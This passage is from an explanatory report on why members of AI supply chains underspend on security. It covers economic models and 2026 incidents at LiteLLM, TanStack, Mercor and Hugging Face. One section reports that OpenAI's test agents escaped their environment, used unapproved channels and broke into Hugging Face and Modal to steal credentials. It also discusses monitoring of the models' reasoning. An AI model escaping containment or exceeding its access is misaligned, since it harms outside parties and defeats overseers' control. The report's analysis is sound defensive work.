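# Incentives for Securing AI Supply Chains: What Regulation, Money and Reputation Have Achieved

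## The AI supply chain and why its members underspend on security

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations and components that go into a working AI system. It includes the makers of processors, the cloud companies that rent them out, the suppliers of training data, the developers of models, the people (often unpaid) who maintain open-source software, and the companies that assemble these parts into a product. Parties that supply a component are called upstream, and those that build on it or use it are called downstream. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen, Struckman and colleagues (2025) model the chain as a network of components, each with the organisation that provides it. They observe that spreading development across many parties blurs responsibility, which makes it harder to enforce quality controls or decide who is liable when something fails.

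A weakness in one component can affect organisations far along the supply chain. In December 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package imitated a component of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, and stole data from the machines of people who installed it. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), cites the incident. Participants in the study broadly agreed that existing cybersecurity practice gives a useful foundation for protecting AI. Much of the difficulty is economic, because the organisation best placed to apply a safeguard often gains little from doing so.

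### Five layers and one product

Plexal and GCSCC divide the chain into five layers.

| Layer | What it contains | An example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processors, servers, the firmware built into them | Maliciously altered firmware |
| Compute infrastructure | Rented or private clusters, storage, automated build pipelines | Malicious or abandoned packages that a pipeline pulls in |
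| Data and models | Training data, labelling, training algorithms, model weights | Poisoned training data, or a model with a hidden trigger |
| Deployment | Software that serves the model, containers, model registries | File formats that let an attacker insert code into a model |
| Integration | Plugins, connections to other services, the user's screen | Plugins with more access than they need |

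Composer 2, a model for writing software that the coding-tool company Cursor launched in March 2026, drew on all of these layers. People used it in Cursor's own tool, which is the integration layer. Cursor built the model by further training Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had made public. Moonshot said Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's training and inference platform, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Fireworks therefore supplied compute and deployment, which relied in turn on the processors in the layer below. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, a vendor's own account, presents Composer as an example of training spread across infrastructure around the world.

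Cursor's launch materials presented Composer 2 as a new Cursor model and did not name Kimi, the Moonshot model it was built on, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. A Cursor co-founder later called the omission "a miss". The omission does not imply that any part of Composer 2 was insecure, but a customer who relied on the launch materials could not have identified the product's most important supplier or assessed it. Cursor's suppliers also soon began to change. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes a partnership under which Cursor would train on SpaceX's hardware and SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor. It also reports that Cursor was training new models from scratch.

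A company that buys an AI-enabled product typically has little or no view of the datasets, model weights or hosting services beneath it, according to RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026), a commentary by Melina Beykou for the London defence think-tank. The choice of components is also enormous. In February 2026 Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models, hosted more than 2.5 million of them.

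There is little evidence on how often organisations have such blind spots. Before a workshop in September 2025, Plexal and Oxford's GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations. Fourteen of them (78%) said that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and five (28%) said that it had changed vendors because of trust or compliance problems. Even for a random sample of this size, the usual 95% margins would run from about 52% to 94% for poor visibility and from about 10% to 53% for changing vendors. This sample was not random, since the respondents were connected to a workshop on the same subject, some shared an employer, and GCSCC itself is listed among their organisations. The survey shows that poor visibility exists even among organisations that think about security a good deal, such as banks, defence contractors and security vendors, but it does not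 measure how common the problem is elsewhere. The question about vendors also did not separate security worries from other compliance problems.

### The practices at issue

Most of the safeguards are ordinary software hygiene, with a few additions for AI:

- Strong login requires a second proof of identity, beyond a password, from anyone who can publish a release.
- Signed releases carry a cryptographic signature, so that a user can check that a file really came from its publisher.
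- Pinned dependencies name the exact version of each outside package, so that a newly published malicious version does not flow in automatically.
- Safe model file formats store only the numbers that make up a model. Some other formats can run hidden code when a user opens the file.
- A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the models and datasets.
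- A provenance record is a cryptographically signed record of where and how someone built a software package.
- A supplier attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it follows stated security practices.
- Prompt fixing means repairing a known flaw quickly and getting the repair to users.

Some items on this list block attacks, while others only provide information, which is useful only if someone acts on it. An SBOM lets a customer find out within minutes whether it uses a component newly found to be dangerous, but a malicious version of a legitimate package looks like any other entry in it. A provenance record can correctly show that a package came from its usual source even when an attacker has taken over that source. Plexal and GCSCC recommend AIBOMs as a defence against poisoned data and models, but an AIBOM would only tell a customer which dataset went into a model, not whether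 that dataset contained poisoned examples.

Nearly all of the work falls upstream, on the party that writes, builds and publishes the component. Much of the benefit falls downstream.

### Costs that fall on somebody else

An externality is a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. *Information Security Economics*, a survey of the field, credits Camp and Wolfram with applying the idea to computer security in 2000. They compared the owner of an insecure computer to someone who burns coal and leaves the neighbours to breathe the smoke. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that a person might happily spend $100 to protect their computer from attack, but hardly $1 to stop attackers using it against Amazon or Microsoft.

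Anderson also had evidence from banking. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a cash-machine withdrawal had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Other differences between the four countries' banking systems may have contributed, but the evidence fits the theory that protection improves when the party able to protect a system also pays for its failure.

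The arithmetic for a software or model supplier can be stark. Suppose that a control costs a supplier 0.3 million a year and cuts its yearly chance of a compromise from 2% to 1%. A compromise would cost the supplier 1 million and each of its 200 customers 0.5 million, or 101 million in all. The control removes one percentage point of risk, so:

- the supplier gains 1% of 1 million, which is 10,000 a year;
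- the supplier and its customers together gain 1% of 101 million, which is 1.01 million a year.

The control is worth more than three times its price to the whole group, but the supplier would lose 290,000 a year by buying it. If the supplier had to bear a share *s* of its customers' losses, its yearly gain from the control would be 0.01 × (1 + 100*s*) million. The supplier therefore buys the control only if it bears at least 29% of those losses, the share at which its gain reaches the yearly price of 0.3 million.

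The threshold depends on the number of customers. With 2,000 customers instead of 200, it would fall to about 3%. With 50, the control would cost more than it saved everyone, and the supplier would be right to refuse it. The supplier may also be unable to bear its share of the loss, which at the 29% threshold would be 30 million. A supplier worth 5 million would go bankrupt first, so the threat of a larger bill would not change its decision. An unpaid maintainer whose package is used in thousands of products would be even less able to pay. The RUSI commentary describes a 2025 attack, known as Shai-Hulud, in which the compromise of a handful of popular packages eventually reached as many as 25,000 projects.

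### What buyers cannot see

Each of the 200 customers gains 5,000 a year from the control, so if each paid the supplier an extra 1,450, the supplier would break even and every customer would still come out ahead. This arrangement is hard to reach because the control also protects customers who refuse to pay, which gives each customer a reason to let the others pay. Customers who are willing to pay also cannot easily tell whether the supplier has installed the control.

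The second obstacle is information asymmetry, because the supplier knows how secure its product is and the customer cannot tell. George Akerlof analysed the problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, and Anderson applied his analysis to security. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. A software supplier that spends heavily on security is like the owner of a good car. It has higher costs than a careless rival, but it cannot charge more for security that customers cannot observe.

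Pressure to release products quickly makes the underspending worse. Anderson argued that in markets where the most popular product tends to win everything, it is rational for a company to ship first and repair later, a policy he summarised as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Early customers choose products for the features they can see.

Financial Cryptography's blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes the comparison with used cars because Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, while sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers. It cites research by the analyst firm Forrester in which nearly all companies rated their own security controls as equally effective, regardless of how much they spent or how many incidents they had. A rule that makes suppliers disclose how secure their products are will help buyers if suppliers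 know this. Otherwise suppliers can only disclose a sincere guess, and someone first has to find out which practices reduce compromises. Suppliers probably know some things that buyers don't and are ignorant of others. A supplier knows whether it requires a second login factor, for example, even if it doesn't know how much safer that makes its customers.

### When one member's care depends on another's

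An organisation may also underspend on security because it expects others to be careless. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, explained this using airlines, which can screen their own bags and still receive a bomb in luggage transferred from another carrier. They then applied the same reasoning to computer networks.

In their numerical example, two firms each face a possible loss of 1,000. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of suffering the loss through its own weakness and a 10% chance of suffering it through the other firm if that firm is also unprotected. Protection costs 185 and removes only the risk from a firm's own weakness. A firm hit both ways still loses only 1,000.

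If the other firm protects itself, a firm can pay 185 for protection or face an expected loss of 200, so protection is worth buying. If the other firm does not, a protected firm pays 185 and still expects to lose 100, for a total of 285. An unprotected firm expects to lose 280, so protection is no longer worth buying. This leaves two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither firm can do better by changing its choice alone. Either both protect themselves at a cost of 185 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280.

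The more unprotected firms share a computer network, the less each gains from protecting itself, because one infected machine can reach all the others. With the same probabilities, a firm among ten whose nine peers are all unprotected would pay at most about 77 for protection, and a firm among fifty would pay at most about 1. Kunreuther and Heal show that this amount falls to zero as the network grows. An AI company's peers are the suppliers whose components run alongside its own in one product. A team that guards its own code carefully gets less for its money if an attacker can get in through any of fifty packages it has not examined.

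This trap is easier to escape than the problem facing the supplier with 200 customers. In the two-firm example, a fine of slightly more than 5 is enough to make each firm protect itself whatever the other does, and once both are protected, neither wants to stop. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could get the same result by refusing to deal with unprotected firms. The supplier in the earlier example would lose 290,000 a year by investing in security no matter how careful everyone else is, so reassurance about others would not change its decision. It will invest only if someone pays it to or forces it to. The airline model also assumes identical firms, which limits how well it fits a real supply chain, where a popular package can infect thousands of customers that could hardly infect it in return.

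### How much one firm should spend

How much security would a firm buy if it thought only of itself? The standard answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Their firm has one set of information to protect. Let *L* be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, and let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. The expected loss is then *vL*. If the firm spends an amount *z*, the chance of success falls to *S(z, v)*, and the firm's net benefit is

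(*v* − *S(z, v)*) × *L* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

The model depends on several conditions. An invulnerable system stays invulnerable, and with no spending the chance that an attack succeeds stays at *v*. Each additional dollar reduces that chance, but by less than the one before. The chance falls smoothly as spending rises, and the firm can bring it as close to zero as it likes without reaching it. The firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes, and the loss is not catastrophic.

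Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending never exceeds *vL*/*e*, or about 37% of the expected loss, for two families of functions that satisfy these conditions: *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β describe how productive the spending is. For example, suppose a firm has an expected loss of 4 million, which falls to 4/(1 + *z*) million when it spends *z* million on security. Spending 1 million halves the expected loss to 2 million, for a total cost of 3 million. Spending 2 million cuts the expected loss to 1.33 million but raises the total cost to 3.33 million. The firm does best to spend 1 million, a quarter of the original expected loss, and accept the remaining expected loss of 2 million. A breach therefore doesn't prove that the victim spent too little for its own interests. Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm may do best to protect moderately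 vulnerable information, because the most vulnerable systems can cost too much to secure.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling was universal, and later work showed that it is not. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, built examples that meet all of the original conditions and call for spending up to 50% of the expected loss. After dropping the technical requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, Willemson could push the figure close to 100%. Hausken had already found counterexamples, though with curves of a different shape. However, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the ceiling to a large class of functions. Roughly, the ceiling holds if each further dollar cuts the *remaining* risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it. In Willemson's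 examples the last dollars cut it by a larger percentage, because they almost eliminate the vulnerability. Some supply-chain controls may well work like that, since a safe file format removes one route of attack outright. Because the 37% ceiling applies only to certain curves, it is a poor rule for setting a budget.

The model is more useful here when it includes other people's losses, an extension that *Investing in Cybersecurity* also describes. In the supplier example, the supplier's own expected loss before it buys the control is 2% of 1 million, or 20,000 a year, and 37% of that is about 7,400. The combined expected loss for everyone is 2.02 million, and 37% of that is about 743,000. The control costs 300,000, which is far too expensive judged by the supplier's own losses but well within the limit when everyone's losses are counted.

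### Two models of an AI provider and its customers

Two recent papers apply this kind of reasoning to AI itself. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider of a large language model and several competing firms that build on it. The players move in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safe.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
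3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Only the downstream firms pay when the provider's model causes an accident, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer unqualified legal advice. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model. Each firm has a target level of safety and pays for whatever the provider's investment has not already covered.

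The provider may nonetheless invest too little. Its work saves every firm money, but it recovers only part of that saving in fees because each firm keeps a share in the bargaining. As a rough illustration, suppose that firms pay by subscription and still do some safety training themselves, that bargaining splits the gains evenly, and that a firm's benefit from the provider's safety data grows with the square root of the amount. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider then invests a quarter of what would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more, but one-to-one bargaining gives them no way to do so. Competition, by contrast, leads the firms themselves to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because lower accident costs help each one take business from rivals.

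In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the firms' finished products changes nothing if the products already exceed it. A higher standard makes the firms meet it, and the provider does not cut its own investment in response. A minimum standard for the provider's AI model leads the firms to do less about safety themselves, but total safety does not fall. Standards that force more investment reduce profit, and a very strict one could discourage firms from using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which no regulator has.

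*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game in which a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm first agree how to split revenue. The developer then sets the product's safety level, and the specialist can raise it further. Safer products earn more, but each extra step of safety costs more than the last. The table works through two cases from the paper, assuming the two sides split revenue equally.

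| Rule | Developer's contribution to safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, each side adds 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.5. A floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone makes the product less safe. The specialist must do whatever is needed to reach 0.49, so the developer can stop contributing and still collect half the revenue, while the specialist's profit almost vanishes. For the one-attribute version of their game, Laufer and colleagues prove that every revenue split that leaves both sides something has some weak floor on the specialist alone that backfires in this way. Suitable floors on both sides have the opposite effect, because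 each side can rely on the other to do its part, and both earn more than they would with no rule.

The same kind of rule backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model but not in Tsoy's. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simplified cost function and its lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining. The order of moves probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue split before the developer invests, so a developer loses little by investing less. In Tsoy's model the bargaining comes after the investment, and a provider that has invested too little must accept lower fees. If the order of moves does matter, rules that bind only the deployers of AI are riskiest where long contracts have already set how revenue is split. Neither paper tests its predictions on data from real firms.

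A larger gap is that both papers deal with ordinary safety errors and leave out the attackers who matter in supply-chain security. An attacker who finds one supplier well defended can move on to the next, whereas improving one chatbot does not make a rival's more likely to give bad advice. Tsoy's formula for accident costs does have the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's two families. But anyone writing a security rule has to expect attackers to read the minimum standard and attack whatever it leaves out, and neither paper models this.

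Plexal and GCSCC end their study by calling for "regulatory, financial and reputational" levers to encourage secure practice, each of which addresses a different part of the problem. A regulatory lever is a legal duty that makes insecurity more expensive for the organisation responsible, through a penalty, an order to pay for harm or exclusion from a market. A financial lever is a payment, price or contract term, such as a grant, an insurance discount or a condition of purchase, that makes an organisation gain money by being secure or lose it by being careless. A reputational lever is public information about an organisation's security, such as a label, a rating or news of a breach, that customers and investors can use to decide whether to reward or avoid it.

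## The LiteLLM, TanStack and Hugging Face incidents of 2026

Three security failures in 2026 are early evidence of how much pressure AI companies and their suppliers already face to secure their systems. In March, attackers modified LiteLLM, a widely used library for calling AI models, to steal passwords and access keys. The malicious code reached companies including Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading AI laboratories. In May, attackers tampered with the TanStack family of JavaScript packages, and their code ran on two computers at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's own AI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In each case, someone could have prevented the damage fairly cheaply but did not act in time.

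### LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM gives developers a single interface to more than 100 AI models. Software built on it often holds the keys to a company's accounts with several AI providers, which makes that software attractive to thieves. TechInformed reported that LiteLLM was downloaded nearly 95 million times a month.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. On 19 March attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM ran the scanner in its release pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and publish each new version. The malicious scanner gave the attackers LiteLLM's publishing credentials, which they used on 24 March to put two malicious versions of the library on PyPI.

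Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the theft in *Security Townhall Updates* to three features of the pipeline they oversaw. All the steps shared one environment, so the scanner could reach secrets it did not need. The publishing credentials were stored there permanently, although short-lived ones were available. LiteLLM had also not pinned Trivy to a known version. According to the release notes for *v1.83.0*, the company paused releases for a week and rebuilt the pipeline with separate environments and short-lived credentials. If a week was enough, the obstacle before March was probably a lack of urgency rather than cost or expertise, since few users would have noticed the work.

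LiteLLM's users also had an easy safeguard. People who ran the official container image (a ready-made package of the software and everything it needs) were not affected because the image pins its dependencies to fixed versions, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The people at risk had installed or upgraded the library that day without specifying a version, or used another tool that did so for them. LiteLLM says the malicious packages were live for about 40 minutes, but it told anyone who had installed the library during a window of more than five hours to check their systems.

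Luck played a part in the discovery of the LiteLLM malware. The official advisory, reproduced by Schaumann (2026) in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, credits an outside researcher, Callum McMahon, with reporting it. According to *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026), a TechCrunch article, the malware was sloppily written and a bug in it had crashed his machine. More careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer.

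Mercor confirmed that the attack had hit it and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected, but did not say what the attackers took. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to hold Mercor data and posted samples. TechInformed reported that Mercor would not say whether that claim was related to LiteLLM, or whether anyone had taken customer or contractor data.

A larger number began to circulate in August. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reported that the malicious releases "may have exposed" credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, stated that the attack had affected all of them, which is a different claim. An organisation was exposed if the malicious code could have read its credentials,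 even if it replaced its keys the same afternoon. The figure doesn't measure how many organisations had credentials stolen or whether thieves used them.

The main commercial penalty fell on Mercor. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reported that Meta had paused all its work with the company indefinitely, according to two unnamed sources, and that other laboratories had begun to reconsider theirs. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) and a Benzinga article also reported Meta's pause, but both relied on WIRED and so add no independent evidence. Meta did not immediately answer Benzinga's request for comment. OpenAI kept its Mercor projects running while it checked whether its proprietary training data had leaked.

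Mercor lost the work during the pause, though Meta may not have meant it as a punishment. Mercor's datasets can reveal how a laboratory trains its models, so Meta had its own secrets to protect until it knew what had happened.

LiteLLM went a week without releases, paid for outside investigators, and later started paying researchers who report flaws. There was little sign that users left. TechInformed recorded about 3.5 million downloads on one day at the end of March, while the monthly figure implies a daily average of about 3.2 million. But automated systems account for many downloads, and weekdays are busier than weekends, so this comparison would only reveal a large loss of users.

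### The certificates on LiteLLM's website

On 25 March, the day after the attack, LiteLLM's website still displayed two security credentials that corporate buyers often ask for, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2, an outside accounting firm reports on a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security.

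The TechCrunch article and Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* report that LiteLLM had obtained both credentials through Delve, a start-up that uses AI to speed up compliance work. A company like Delve helps to assemble the evidence, and an independent auditor should then judge it. Delve faced accusations that it had misled customers about whether they complied, partly by generating fake data. Those allegations concern Delve's business in general and do not establish that LiteLLM's paperwork was false. However, LiteLLM soon announced that it would seek both credentials again with help from another compliance company, Vanta, and independent auditors.

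The value of a certificate depends on how often careless suppliers fail to get one. Suppose that half of all suppliers are careful and that 95% of the careful ones pass an audit. If only 20% of careless suppliers pass, a buyer who sees a certificate can be 83% confident that the supplier is careful. If 90% of careless suppliers pass, the buyer's confidence is 51%, barely above the 50% it would be without a certificate. Such a certificate does little to solve Akerlof's problem, because buyers still can't tell careful suppliers from careless ones.

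Even a strict audit might have missed the weaknesses exploited in March. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a sound process for finding and managing its risks, but such a company can still let a scanner read its publishing credentials. A customer who took LiteLLM's certificates as evidence of a safe release pipeline was therefore reading too much into them, though the attack doesn't prove that the certificates were worthless.

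### TanStack and OpenAI

Developers use TanStack's open-source packages to build web applications. In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages through the project's own release process. The attack was part of a wider campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which hit more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and a Python package from the AI developer Mistral, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the campaign. These figures do not show how many organisations were harmed.

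OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. The company found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data or altered its software, but the same repositories held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps, which let a computer distinguish a real OpenAI app from a fake one. OpenAI replaced the certificates and told everyone who used its Mac apps to update them by 12 June, after which older versions might stop working. Updating took each user a few minutes, and they had to do it because of a weakness in a library that most of them had never heard of.

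After an earlier attack involving Axios, another JavaScript library, OpenAI began rolling out settings that make a computer refuse any package newer than a minimum age. The settings would have protected OpenAI, but the two devices had not yet received them. A company that suffers when its own machines fail has good reason to protect them, so the economic theory predicts that OpenAI would invest in this safeguard. It did, but too slowly, and a bigger penalty would probably have changed little beyond the speed of the rollout.

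Requiring package versions to reach a minimum age before installation is an easy and effective defence. A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions of March, which PyPI removed within hours. But the rule works partly because other people do not follow it. McMahon discovered the LiteLLM malware because it ran on his machine. If everyone waited a day, no early victim would raise the alarm, and the defence would depend on registries and security companies examining new packages before anyone installs them.

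TanStack's maintainers controlled the release process that the attackers took over. But the project gives its software away, so users who are unhappy with its security can't withhold payment. They can switch to another library, but switching takes work, and the maintainers lose no sales income as a result.

### What a provenance record proves

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance records, which some customers treat as a sign of safety. Such a record comes about as follows:

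1. A build service turns the project's source code into a package and computes a fingerprint of the finished file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The service writes down the fingerprint, the location of the source code and the build process it followed, and signs this record cryptographically.
3. A user who downloads the package computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches, that the signature is genuine and that the source is the expected one.

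These checks catch a package that someone altered after the build, or built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password. They do not examine what the code does. The attackers in May used TanStack's own release process, so the records of where the packages came from were accurate.

LiteLLM suffered both kinds of attack in one year. In March the attackers bypassed its normal release process and uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI. A customer who required a provenance record from LiteLLM's own pipeline would have rejected them. LiteLLM later added such records, hoping to assure users that its releases were "safe and from us". On 21 October, however, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version, as LiteLLM put it.

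Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains that LiteLLM accidentally published an internal tool's master key in May. The company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. In October an attacker used it to gain control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, to get bug fixes out faster, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. This looks like the trade of safety for speed that Anderson described, but the original rule might not have stopped the attack. Wang points out that the attacker had enough control to switch it off, though doing so would have left more obvious traces.

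The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). One company's automated systems can download a package many times, so the number of organisations was probably much smaller. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. Within hours, the attacker was nevertheless testing which AI models stolen cloud accounts could run. The owners of stolen accounts are billed for such use.

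The second compromise is discouraging because LiteLLM had strong reasons to improve after March. By its own account, it rebuilt its pipeline, hired outside auditors and offered rewards for reports of supply-chain flaws. Those measures mainly addressed how the March attackers had got in, and the company still failed to revoke a key it knew it had exposed. We cannot tell from a single relapse whether the pressure on LiteLLM was too weak or whether a well-motivated company overlooked something.

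After the October attack, LiteLLM revoked every credential it thought the attacker could have reached and stopped signing releases with a stored key. Trail of Bits also reviewed its security, in a programme run with OpenAI. The attack had not affected customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release, so the risk fell on users of the public version.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents got around the restrictions, exchanged information through unapproved channels, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. They obtained some private data and a range of internal credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until 20 July, and it announced its involvement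 the next day.

OpenAI made most of the relevant choices. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not applied all the safeguards it uses on its public products to these tests. In later experiments, running the models with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company says the version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

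Some of the missing safeguards were left out because they would have restricted the model, making a test of its most dangerous capabilities less informative. This reason applies less to monitoring, which can be done without restricting the model.

Before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

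A company whose public product misbehaves loses customers, while the failure of an internal test may hurt an outsider such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. This externality is probably only part of the explanation, because OpenAI also had a good deal at stake. In the same weeks, the agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, which even a purely selfish company would have wanted to prevent. OpenAI therefore probably underestimated what its models could do, as well as giving too little weight to the harm to others.

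The agents broke into Hugging Face using credentials that some of its users had left exposed in public, as well as flaws in its software that nobody had previously reported. Fixing these weaknesses would have protected Hugging Face from many attackers, but only OpenAI could have stopped these agents before they reached anyone else. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform.

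OpenAI quickly came under reputational pressure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked it to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and to release the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) described similar demands from other AI executives. OpenAI responded by promising a technical report, without giving a date. It published the report on 26 August, the same day that the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation.

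OpenAI also changed its practices. It now requires monitoring when models above a certain capability use tools in tests or training runs, and it has specified who can stop a run. It paused one form of training on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company describes the cost as significant but gives no figure. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this came from public pressure, because OpenAI's next models were more capable and would have needed stronger safeguards anyway.

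In August, fifteen US state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that it "may have violated State and federal law", according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, and California issued another on 30 September. These steps oblige OpenAI to produce documents and might lead to lawsuits or settlements, but they are not penalties. The Next Web noted that European rules on reporting incidents might not cover the internal model that did most of the damage.

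### Where the penalties landed

Customers can usually put pressure only on the companies they buy from. The March attack spread from Trivy to LiteLLM and then to Mercor, where it threatened the secrets of Mercor's clients. Meta could suspend its contract with Mercor, but the contract gave it no power over LiteLLM or Trivy's developer, Aqua Security. Mercor could have pressed LiteLLM, but open-source licences generally disclaim responsibility for losses, and Mercor had no price to renegotiate because the library is free.

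Mercor bears some of the blame, because pinning its version of LiteLLM would probably have protected it if it was using the library in the ordinary way. Losing Meta's work gives Mercor and its competitors a strong reason to pin in future. But LiteLLM's maintainers could have protected all its users at once. If each of the 2,500 organisations in the exposure estimate needed just one hour to secure its own use of the library, the total would be 2,500 hours, more than one person works in a year. The organisations would also have to repeat the work for every other package they use.

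The pressure over the Hugging Face breach did reach OpenAI, the party best placed to prevent it. OpenAI is large and well known and had publicly accepted responsibility, so its critics and the attorneys general knew whom to pursue. The attackers in the other two incidents were criminals who hid their identities. Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group investigators later linked to the March attack on LiteLLM, but Martin's report describes the October attacker as unidentified.

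The public also learned of these incidents because something went wrong, and in some cases because somebody chose to disclose it. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta said that their own AI systems had also gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Dempsey cites one account of tens of thousands of such incidents across the leading laboratories. Much of what the public knows about the causes comes from the companies that made the mistakes, which have the best access to the facts but also an interest in how the incidents are presented. LiteLLM had to correct parts of what it first said about the October attack.

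Attacks that a safeguard prevented go unreported, so a collection of incidents cannot show which safeguards work. Suppose that 100 suppliers report a compromise in a year and that 90 of them held a security certificate. If 9,000 of the 10,000 suppliers in the market are certified, the rate of compromise is 1% among both certified and uncertified suppliers, and the certificate does not help a buyer judge a supplier's risk. If 9,900 are certified, the rates are about 0.9% and 10%, and the certificate appears very useful for judging risk. The incident reports are identical in both markets. Even in the second market, the certificate might not have made anyone safer, because the suppliers that applied for it may already have been more careful.

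## US federal purchasing rules for secure software, 2021 to 2026

The United States government may be one of the few customers that can change how a supplier builds its software. Most of the software it buys is the same commercial technology that private businesses use, according to a Cybersecurity Dive article on federal security rules, so a supplier that secures its release process to win a federal contract also protects its other customers.

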